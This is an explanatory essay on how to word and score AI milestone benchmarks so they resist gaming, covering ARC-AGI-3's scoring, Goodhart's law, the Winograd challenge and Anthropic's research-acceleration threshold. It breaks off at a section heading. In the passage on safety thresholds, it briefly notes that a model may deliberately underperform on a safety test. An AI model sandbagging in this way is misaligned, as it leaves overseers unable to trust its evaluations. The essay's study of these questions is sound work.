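# Designing benchmarks and metrics that certify AI milestones and resist gaming

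## What an AI milestone is and why certifying one is hard

An AI milestone is a stated level of ability that someone sets out to certify a program has reached, such as proving a theorem nobody has proved or matching untrained people at puzzles they have never seen. Certifiers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies advertise their models with benchmark scores, and a few organisations pay prizes for them. Certifiers observe only the score and have to infer the ability from it, and most of the difficulties in certifying a milestone come from that inference.

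A decision of this kind came up in December 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs ARC-AGI-3 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), a benchmark made up of small computer games without instructions. At each step, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal moves, and must work out the rules and what counts as winning from the effects of those moves (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). People can solve all of the games, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

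*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this benchmark under one test set-up and 70.3% under another. In the 70.3% run, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, while in the 100% run it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The ranking also depends on the set-up. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the notes-only comparison with 81.2%, but the table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, behind Astra's 100%.

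Whether Astra has reached 100% depends on which kind of score counts. ARC Prize reports both. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an ARC Prize post about an earlier model, explains that one set-up compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Reporting both scores works for a leaderboard, but awarding a prize requires a yes-or-no decision.

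### The terms, in one small task

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that includes this question: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Which is too large, the trophy (A) or the suitcase (B)? The answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the test's history.

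A hundred such questions make a benchmark, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. Guessing yields about 50% and people get around 95%, so someone certifying human-level performance might set the pass mark, the score at which the milestone counts as reached, at 90%. The grader is whatever decides whether an answer is correct. Here it can be a few lines of code that compare a letter with an answer key, but grading an essay requires a person or another model.

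Testing a language model requires software that sends it the sentence, reads its reply and gives the grader a letter. This software is called the harness, and in longer tasks it also keeps the model's memory and carries out its actions. A careless harness can make a score wrong. If it looks only for the letter A, a model that correctly replies "the trophy, obviously" gets no credit. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent*, the ARC-AGI-3 harness accepts either ordinary text that contains the name of a legal move or a structured reply with exactly one move, and it asks the model again when the structured reply is malformed.

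The trophy question is now useless as a test. Writers on AI have cited it hundreds of times, so the training data of a model trained on the web very likely includes both the question and its answer. Administrators therefore withhold some tasks from developers, known as a held-out set. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the questions of this type, kept 60 unpublished. ARC Prize has two sets of hidden tasks. It sends the "semi-private" tasks to AI companies' servers to test their models, and concedes that some may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties ever have access to the "private" tasks.

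### Who certifies, and for what purpose

ARC Prize runs public contests and also evaluates commercial models, two jobs that are easy to confuse. In the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) would award the grand prize to the first eligible entry that scored 85% on the private set at a cost of about $2.50 per task. Entries had no internet access, which excluded every model that runs only on its maker's servers. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set instead and publishes the results, but awards no prize for them.

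This is how Astra could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 while the $700,000 grand prize for the same benchmark stayed unclaimed. The winning contest entry, from Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%, and Faisal notes that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline. A contest administrator has to choose a winner and pay, so the rules must hold up against thousands of people who want the money. An evaluator's readers want to know what a model can do, so a second, labeled score is often more useful to them than a single verdict.

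Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. ARC Prize takes donations from AI labs whose models it tests. Its safeguards are to disclose every donor, deny sponsors access to hidden tasks, and require staff with a stake in a lab to withdraw from decisions about that lab.

Finally, developers report on their own systems. They know the systems best and have the most to gain from a high score. Zeng and colleagues published a score of 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for a harness they had built. They disclosed that ARC Prize had not verified the score, and that they had rerun every game scoring below 80 with a second model and kept the better result. Readers can therefore take the reruns into account when judging the score. ARC Prize recognises a score as verified only if it comes from the hidden test set through ARC Prize's own process.

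### False passes and false failures

A certifier can make two errors. A false pass occurs when a system reaches the pass mark without having the ability, and a false failure occurs when a system has the ability but misses the mark.

ARC-AGI-3 has produced one possible false pass and one possible false failure. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, inside a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game already known to the testers and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Anyone judging by the known game alone would have certified a skill at learning new games that the system did not have. The possible false failure is GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score, which OpenAI disputed in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

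A false pass awards prize money that is hard to recover. It also misleads people who rely on the certificate. A buyer may deploy a system that cannot do the work, or researchers may abandon a problem that is still open. A false failure denies the prize to people who earned it and leaves regulators and safety teams unprepared for an ability that already exists. Which error is worse depends on how the certificate is used. A false failure usually matters less in a contest, since a capable system can enter again next year. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, a false failure is probably the worse mistake.

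ARC Prize guards mainly against false passes. To reduce what it calls "false-positives of AGI progress", it tries to give people and machines the same test procedure, so that neither benefits from extra information or strategy. Such precautions also cause false failures. For instance, ARC Prize does not let models execute code by default, so a model that would have solved a game by writing a short program cannot do so.

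The number of attempts also matters, because a pass mark that is safe for a single candidate may be far too low for many. Faisal counts 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams across the two ARC contests of 2026. If just one in ten thousand incapable entries passed, there would be about ten false winners, quite possibly more than the genuine ones.

### Goodhart's law

Developers can see the benchmark and work towards it, which is a bigger problem than luck. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it. They write G for the goal (here, the ability) and M for the measure (here, the score).

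**Regressional.** Let M = G + noise. Whoever selects for a high M then selects for ability and for lucky noise together, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure escapes this. If ability and noise are both normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, the expected ability of a system with score M is

average + (variance of G ÷ variance of M) × (M − average).

If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10 for ability and 5 for noise, ability accounts for 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8, of the variance in scores, and a system that scores 85 has an expected ability of 78. Kocijan and colleagues quote a benchmark example from Trichelair and colleagues. If ten programs answer Winograd's two-way questions at random, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the best of them scores above 55%.

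How much harm this does depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect stays weak when the noise is normally distributed. If the noise instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than ability has, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores, so the highest scorers tend to be the less able ones in that group. Exploits look more like the thick-tailed case, since most systems gain nothing from a flaw in the grader and a few gain enormously.

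In the **extremal** variant, selection pushes systems into a range where the old relation between score and ability no longer holds. People who can resolve the pronoun in the trophy sentence usually understand the sentence, but a language model trained on half a trillion words is far outside the range in which anyone had observed that connection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the behaviour changes sharply.

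A **causal** failure occurs when someone raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that grades answers may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Developers who then select for high scores from that model get longer answers that are no better.

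In the **adversarial** case, a second party has its own aims. The administrator wants to find ability, but a contestant who wants the prize may fill a harness with strategies for games that are already public. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward.

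The variants often occur together, but they need different remedies. A longer test reduces noise, which helps against the regressional variant, but it doesn't stop a contestant who has found a flaw in the grader from exploiting it.

### Two early contests

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, turned the idea into an annual contest in 1991, with an award for the most human-seeming program and a much larger grand prize that nobody ever won.

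Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, described the first Loebner contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers had limited each conversation to one topic to give the programs a chance. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", where a non sequitur can pass for wit, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. Three judges took a woman answering questions about Shakespeare for a computer, one of them because the judge thought no human would know so much. The contest therefore produced both false passes and false failures. Shieber objected that the format rewarded evasion and tricks and gave nobody a reason to work on understanding language. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to abolish the contest.

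Levesque designed the Winograd Schema Challenge to close these loopholes. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. A program must choose between two answers, so it cannot change the subject. Each question has a twin, identical except for a word or two, with the opposite answer, and the administrator picks one of the pair at random. A rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" is right for one twin and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. Levesque also excluded questions that word association could answer. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" would not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

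The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016, with a $25,000 prize from the software company Nuance. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58% on 60 preliminary questions. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 of the original questions, and by November another had reached 90.1%.

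Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded that the score could not show whether those models had common sense. The test was large enough, since a hundred questions easily distinguish a true rate of 50% from one of 95%. But the questions gave away more answers than their writers had thought. Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word patterns gave away 37 of the 273, including one about a tree that crashes through a roof, where "repaired" points to the roof. The survey also reports a 2021 analysis by Elazar and colleagues, who additionally blamed lax scoring and knowledge picked up from the training data, and saw performance drop significantly when they corrected for these flaws. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) attributes the failure to a weakness the challenge shares with the Turing test, which is that a system can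 exploit the test without having the intelligence it was meant to demonstrate.

Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in an email in February 2011. He expected the challenge to attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would handle one narrow kind of question without advancing understanding. The evidence counts against the test, but it doesn't show how much common sense later models have. Elazar and colleagues studied models trained on labelled examples of the task, and Kocijan and colleagues wrote about systems from 2022 and earlier.

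Charles Ortiz and others had suggested in 2013 that the challenge could be fixed by making each system explain its choice. The organisers decided against this because they had no clear way to grade an explanation. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that the decision hastened the challenge's defeat, but add that if explanations had been required, they would probably have ended up writing about how hard the explanations were to evaluate.

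## Wording the milestone so that it can be tested

A milestone is testable if two strangers looking at the same results would agree on whether it has been met. Terms like "general intelligence" and "automates AI research" fail this test, because two well-informed people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still argue over whether the term applies. The method of judging also has to be settled in advance, which the Winograd organisers could not do for written explanations.

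Suppose the claim is that a model can do school mathematics. A testable rule has to define the ability (only arithmetic, or geometry and proofs as well?) and the population of tasks, meaning all the problems the claim covers, from which the test takes a sample. It also has to state what evidence is enough, for instance 90% correct final answers on 500 problems, with one attempt at each and no calculator. Finally, it has to name who draws the problems, runs the model and settles disputed answers. Otherwise, the developer can pick easy problems.

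### Construct validity

Two strangers can also agree on a score that measures the wrong thing. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1950s with personality tests, since nobody can observe a personality directly and compare it with the result. They used the term "construct validity" for how well a score measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and describes several ways to check it. These include checking whether the tasks cover every important part of the ability and whether the score predicts performance outside the test. Benchmarks can also be compared with each other, since scores on a reasoning test should correlate much more strongly with scores on other reasoning tests than with scores on, for example, a vocabulary test.

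Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers make such checks. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered the same questions about each.

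Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions concerned something experts disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from easily available data. Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance. Just 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

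These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Even specialists with a written list of questions often applied it differently. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, which include some of the most cited ones.

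Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and the first four concern what goes into the test. Designers should define the ability, state what it excludes, and measure nothing else. A benchmark that demands answers in a strict computer format partly tests formatting, so Bean and colleagues suggest testing that skill separately or allowing retries. The questions should represent the whole population of tasks. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and a model that solves its problems may still fail with larger numbers. Designers who reuse old questions should report the weaknesses that come with them.

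The other recommendations concern how far to trust the result. Designers should prepare for contamination (test questions reaching a model before the test), report statistical uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and justify the claim that the score measures the ability. Studying errors is the easiest way to check that claim. If most failures on a reasoning test come from misread instructions, the test is measuring something other than reasoning.

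The review applies this advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. Its creators wrote the questions from scratch, had people check them, and noted that arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning. They did not analyse errors or keep back a hidden test set. Models later did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics but weaker evidence of "logical reasoning", a phrase its creators also used.

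### Wordings for general intelligence

The most exact way to word a milestone towards general intelligence is as a file size. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives the reason: "intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." Since 2006 Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has paid people to compress a piece of English Wikipedia without losing a character. The current file, enwik9, is one gigabyte.

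Prediction links compression to knowledge. If a program gives the next character in a text a probability p, recording that character takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit at a probability of 50% and only 0.15 bits at 90%. Better predictions therefore make smaller files, and predicting an encyclopedia well takes knowledge of language and of the world. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* illustrates this with a passage about web formats with twelve words removed. Someone who knows no English could restore very few of them, while an expert on markup languages could restore nearly all.

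Contestants must count the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file. Without that condition, a contestant could hide the whole text inside the program. The Hutter Prize rules set the award at

€500,000 × (L − S) ÷ L,

where L is the previous record and S the new total, and they pay nothing for an improvement below 1%. In July 2026 Vladimir Ivanov cut the record from 108,521,870 to 100,424,672 bytes, an improvement of 7.5%, and won €37,300.

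This rule is close to ideal for strangers to apply, because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the measurement. Its construct validity is more doubtful. Critics object that contestants can tune their programs to this one file. The organisers answer that programs that learn the patterns of language for themselves will beat hand-tuned ones and will also compress other texts well. That may be true, but the contest has no second file to check it on.

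The size limit also excludes large language models, whose parameters can take up more space than enwik9 itself. Contestants could instead submit a small untrained network that learns as it reads the file, but the organisers found the best of these too slow for their time limit of about 50 hours. Between July 2019 and September 2024 the record fell by only 5%, so it reflected little of the progress language models made in those years, from writing shaky paragraphs to passing professional exams.

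Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to any definition that rests on skill at a fixed task, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. His formula raises the score for tasks that differ greatly from what the system has met before, and lowers it for built-in knowledge and practice. If one program plays good chess after fifty games and another needs fifty million to play equally well, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

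Applying the formula would require a figure for everything a system knew and practised beforehand, which nobody outside the developer has for a commercial model. ARC Prize instead uses hidden puzzles as a substitute for novelty and a computing limit as a substitute for efficiency. Its 2026 contest on an earlier set of puzzles keeps the 85% pass mark and holds entries to the computing limits of Kaggle, the website that hosts it, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Outsiders can apply this rule, but it is looser than the definition because a team can train its program on millions of home-made puzzles before the contest, and the computing limit covers only the test itself.

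Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, took a third approach and listed specific tests. One of its questions asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI, and it counts a system only if it can

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
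- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to do all four tasks. It should also be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game, so that nobody can pass by combining four specialised programs.

Specific tests can age badly. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so the Metaculus administrators have had to work out from old transcripts what its judges would have asked. Forecasters have pointed out that a judge could unmask a modern chatbot by asking it to break its maker's terms of service, which would be a flaw in the test rather than in the system's intelligence. The SAT condition has a worse problem, because a model trained on much of the web has very probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check because companies rarely publish what is in their training data.

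In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. But the rule requires a single model to pass all four, so the milestone was further from being met than his count suggests. A newer model could quite possibly do so, but someone would have to run all four tests under the stated conditions, and developers have little reason to spend 100 hours on a 1984 Atari game.

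The list does have merit, because without one nobody could check predictions about "weakly general AI", including those of the list's critics. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) predicted that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four, since it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. By Mollick's count, a model passed it before any passed the Atari test.

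### Contracts that depended on "AGI"

The wording of a milestone can affect more than a forecaster's score. For OpenAI and Microsoft, billions of dollars depended on the definition of AGI. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open which kinds of work count, how much is "most" and what would prove it. Under the companies' original agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early.

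In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a company could earn that sum by selling advertising around a mediocre model, or lose money on a brilliant one during a price war. Applying the words "able to generate" would also have required a forecast, which the two companies could have disagreed about.

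In late 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached. Willison (2026), a software developer who has collected their statements, quotes the new terms, under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. This removed OpenAI's power to rule on its own claim, but the announcement did not say what evidence the panel would need, and the experts would have had to apply the same vague definition.

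They never had to use it. On April 27, 2026 the companies replaced the agreement, and The Decoder reports that the AGI clause is gone. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads as the end of the AGI condition. The companies settled on calendar dates after trying a definition, a profit figure and a panel. That was probably sensible for a contract, since they needed to know when payments end and didn't need to know whether a machine is intelligent.

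### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

A safety policy can't substitute a date in this way, because it has to respond to an ability whenever it arrives. Anthropic has a threshold for the point at which AI starts to speed up AI research. The worry is a feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next one faster than people can make it safe. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on version 3.1 of the policy, a model could meet the threshold either by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or by automating research in a way that dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The threshold has since changed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for automated research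 among the changes since the previous report.

A milestone defined as a "doubling" needs to specify what doubles, such as an engineer's output or the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, cautions that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his model. Even if he is right, progress would not necessarily double, because researchers also wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

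In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions, and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it replaced researchers. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company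 that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR also made its own measurement. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR used an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

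Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would be a problem of construct validity in the index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

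The threshold in version 3.1 counts only the acceleration that comes from automation. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. The overall pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the confidence interval and 2.4 at the top. The measurements therefore do not show whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of progress by October.

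On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met. In an amended securities filing, the company said it had based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. An expectation can trigger precautions before the danger arrives, as an early warning should, but it is much harder for an outsider to check than a measurement, because two people with the same data can expect different things.

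Outsiders don't have the same data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since the threshold concerns acceleration, but a company with trade secrets would want the same redactions. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they cannot repeat the judgment. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the disagreement.

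### When crossing the line brings duties

The administrator of a contest has to guard against inflated claims, because contestants study the rules for the easiest way to pass. A safety threshold invites understatement, since a company that would have to add safeguards and answer to outside reviewers has a reason to look for the easiest way to stay below it. For example, "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described an estimate just below two, but it suggested to readers that the margin was comfortable.

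Prize money also gives contestants a reason to disclose evidence. The Hutter Prize pays only after contestants publish their source code and the public has had 30 days to comment, and ARC Prize removes winners who refuse to make their solutions open source. A developer facing a safety threshold has no such reward. A program rarely reaches 85% on hidden puzzles by accident, but a low score on a safety test can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the developer didn't try hard to bring it out, or that the model deliberately underperformed.

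The wording can compensate for an uncertain measurement by specifying who bears the burden of proof. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above two, so Anthropic was below the threshold if an evaluator must show that progress has doubled, but over it if the developer must rule out a doubling. Placing the burden on the developer suits a dangerous ability better, but it will cause false alarms, and a company that expects many of them may weaken or abandon the policy.

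Incentives don't explain everything here. Anthropic did declare its threshold met, although the evidence would have allowed it to wait. It did so in a document for investors, some of whom may see faster research as good news, and it had legal reasons to disclose risks. A company can have motives both to declare a threshold met and to hold off, which is another argument for letting somebody else decide.

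### A vague milestone, rewritten

The claim "AI can automate AI research" needs more precise wording before it can be tested, and the choice of tasks matters most. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and experienced forecasters what would change their minds about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. Both groups said that AI beating people on day-long research tasks would have little effect on their views, because many of them already expected this by 2027. If AI outperformed researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their median estimates of the chance of such an acceleration would rise to around 20%. A rule based on month-long projects might read as follows.

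> An AI system meets the milestone if its work is at least as good as a professional researcher's on 30 or more of 50 machine-learning projects. An independent evaluator draws the projects at random from 300 that universities and companies have submitted, each about a month's work for one person. The developer hands over the system before the draw and cannot change it afterwards. The system and the researcher have the same computing budget, nobody helps the system, and running it costs no more than the researcher's pay. Three outside reviewers compare each pair of reports without knowing which is which, and the majority decides. The evaluator rules on disputes and publishes every verdict.

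The random draw prevents the developer from choosing favourable projects, and the early handover prevents it from preparing for the ones drawn. A system that equals the researchers on exactly half of all such projects would have about a 10% chance of reaching 30 by luck. The test is expensive because the researchers' work alone takes 50 skilled months, and the reviewers have to read a hundred reports. The reviewers may also recognise the machine's writing style, which would spoil the blind comparison.

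The rule is narrower than the sentence it replaces. It doesn't test whether a system can decide which projects are worth doing, and a system could pass without doubling anyone's pace of progress if chips were the bottleneck. An accurate certificate would therefore read "completes month-long machine-learning projects as well as professionals do" and would not mention automating research. If the same test were to trigger safety duties, the burden of proof would have to shift to the developer. The evaluator would control the tools and how much effort went into getting the system's best performance, and the duties would apply unless the system fell well short of passing, say by matching the researchers on fewer than 15 of the 50 projects.

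## Choosing the score, the human baseline and the pass mark

The proposed rule for month-long research projects counts the projects on which a system does at least as well as a professional. An administrator could also score the same work by reviewers' average mark, the number of experiments the system ran, or what the work cost. These scores can rank the same systems differently, and they all mean little without a human baseline and a pass mark.

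### What to count

Most benchmarks score a system by the share of tasks it solves. One example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that ARC Prize released a year before its games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The answer is right or wrong, so the score is easy to compute and explain, but it doesn't show how the system found the answer. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe a 2020 contest on the first version of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, which was meant to measure reasoning. The best entry solved only 20% of the hidden puzzles, but all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by brute force, trying huge numbers of candidate programs until one fitted.

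Scoring the quality of the work suits essays, software and research, where two acceptable answers can differ a great deal. But it needs judges, who disagree and cost money. Comparing two reports side by side is usually easier than marking each out of ten, but it shows only which is better, not by how much.

Whether a system passes can depend on how much money is spent running it. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues. The grand prize mark was 85%, so only the more expensive run exceeded it.

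Cost is also hard to compare with a human's. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize estimates that it paid its human testers $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, and that the energy a tester's brain used would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. Astra was thus either 27 times or half a million times as expensive as a person. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost next to the score and leaves readers to weigh the two, which seems wiser than merging them into one number. (A contest can set a spending limit instead.)

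ARC Prize chose to score its games by counting actions, meaning the moves a player makes. A player who works out the rules quickly needs fewer moves than one who tries buttons at random. Moves also mean the same thing for people and machines. Reasoning and tool calls that don't change the game don't count, so a system can think for hours before each move. The score measures how much experience a system needs to learn a game, but not how much computing it needs.

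### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC Prize turns the action counts into a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). If h is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and a is the number the system took, the system's score for that level is

(h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A system that never finishes a level gets zero for that level. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on, because the early levels are easy and partly a matter of luck. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

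Suppose a game has five levels and a system is slower than the human baseline on two of them.

| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 1.15 (capped) | 2 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 5 | 3.20 |

The last column adds up to 11.25, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 75%. The system used 140 actions against the human 120, only 17% more, but squaring increases the penalty for its two slow levels. Without the cap, its quick solution to level 2 would have counted as 4.00 and raised the game score to 113%, which would have hidden its trouble with level 3.

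A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. A system that finishes only the first four levels can score at most 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%, however fast it plays.

ARC Prize has published two versions of the cap on level scores. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* limits h ÷ a to 1.15 and then squares it, so the maximum level score is 1.32. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give the maximum as 1.15. Using the formula's cap instead would raise the score in the example from 75% to 77.3%.

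The difference matters more near the pass mark. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a 100% score as matching or beating the human baseline on every level. But a system with the maximum score on levels 1 to 4 can take 20% more actions than the baseline on level 5 and still get 100% for the game. Under the squared version, it can take 68% more. An administrator awarding $700,000 should state which version applies.

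To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible. That is true for the level itself, since finishing with five times the human number of actions would earn only 4%. But a system stopped on level 2 also loses whatever it would have earned on later levels, because players have to finish each level to reach the next.

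The forum commenter momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that RHAE penalizes any performance below the human baseline and doesn't reflect any above it, making it nearly a yes-or-no measure. This exaggerates the penalty, since a system that needs 20% more actions than the baseline still scores 69%. But momom2 is right about performance above the baseline. With its most thorough reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average, and its score of 98.6% doesn't show this. RHAE is therefore acceptable for certifying that a system matches human performance, but it can't measure how far a system exceeds it.

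### Which human sets the baseline

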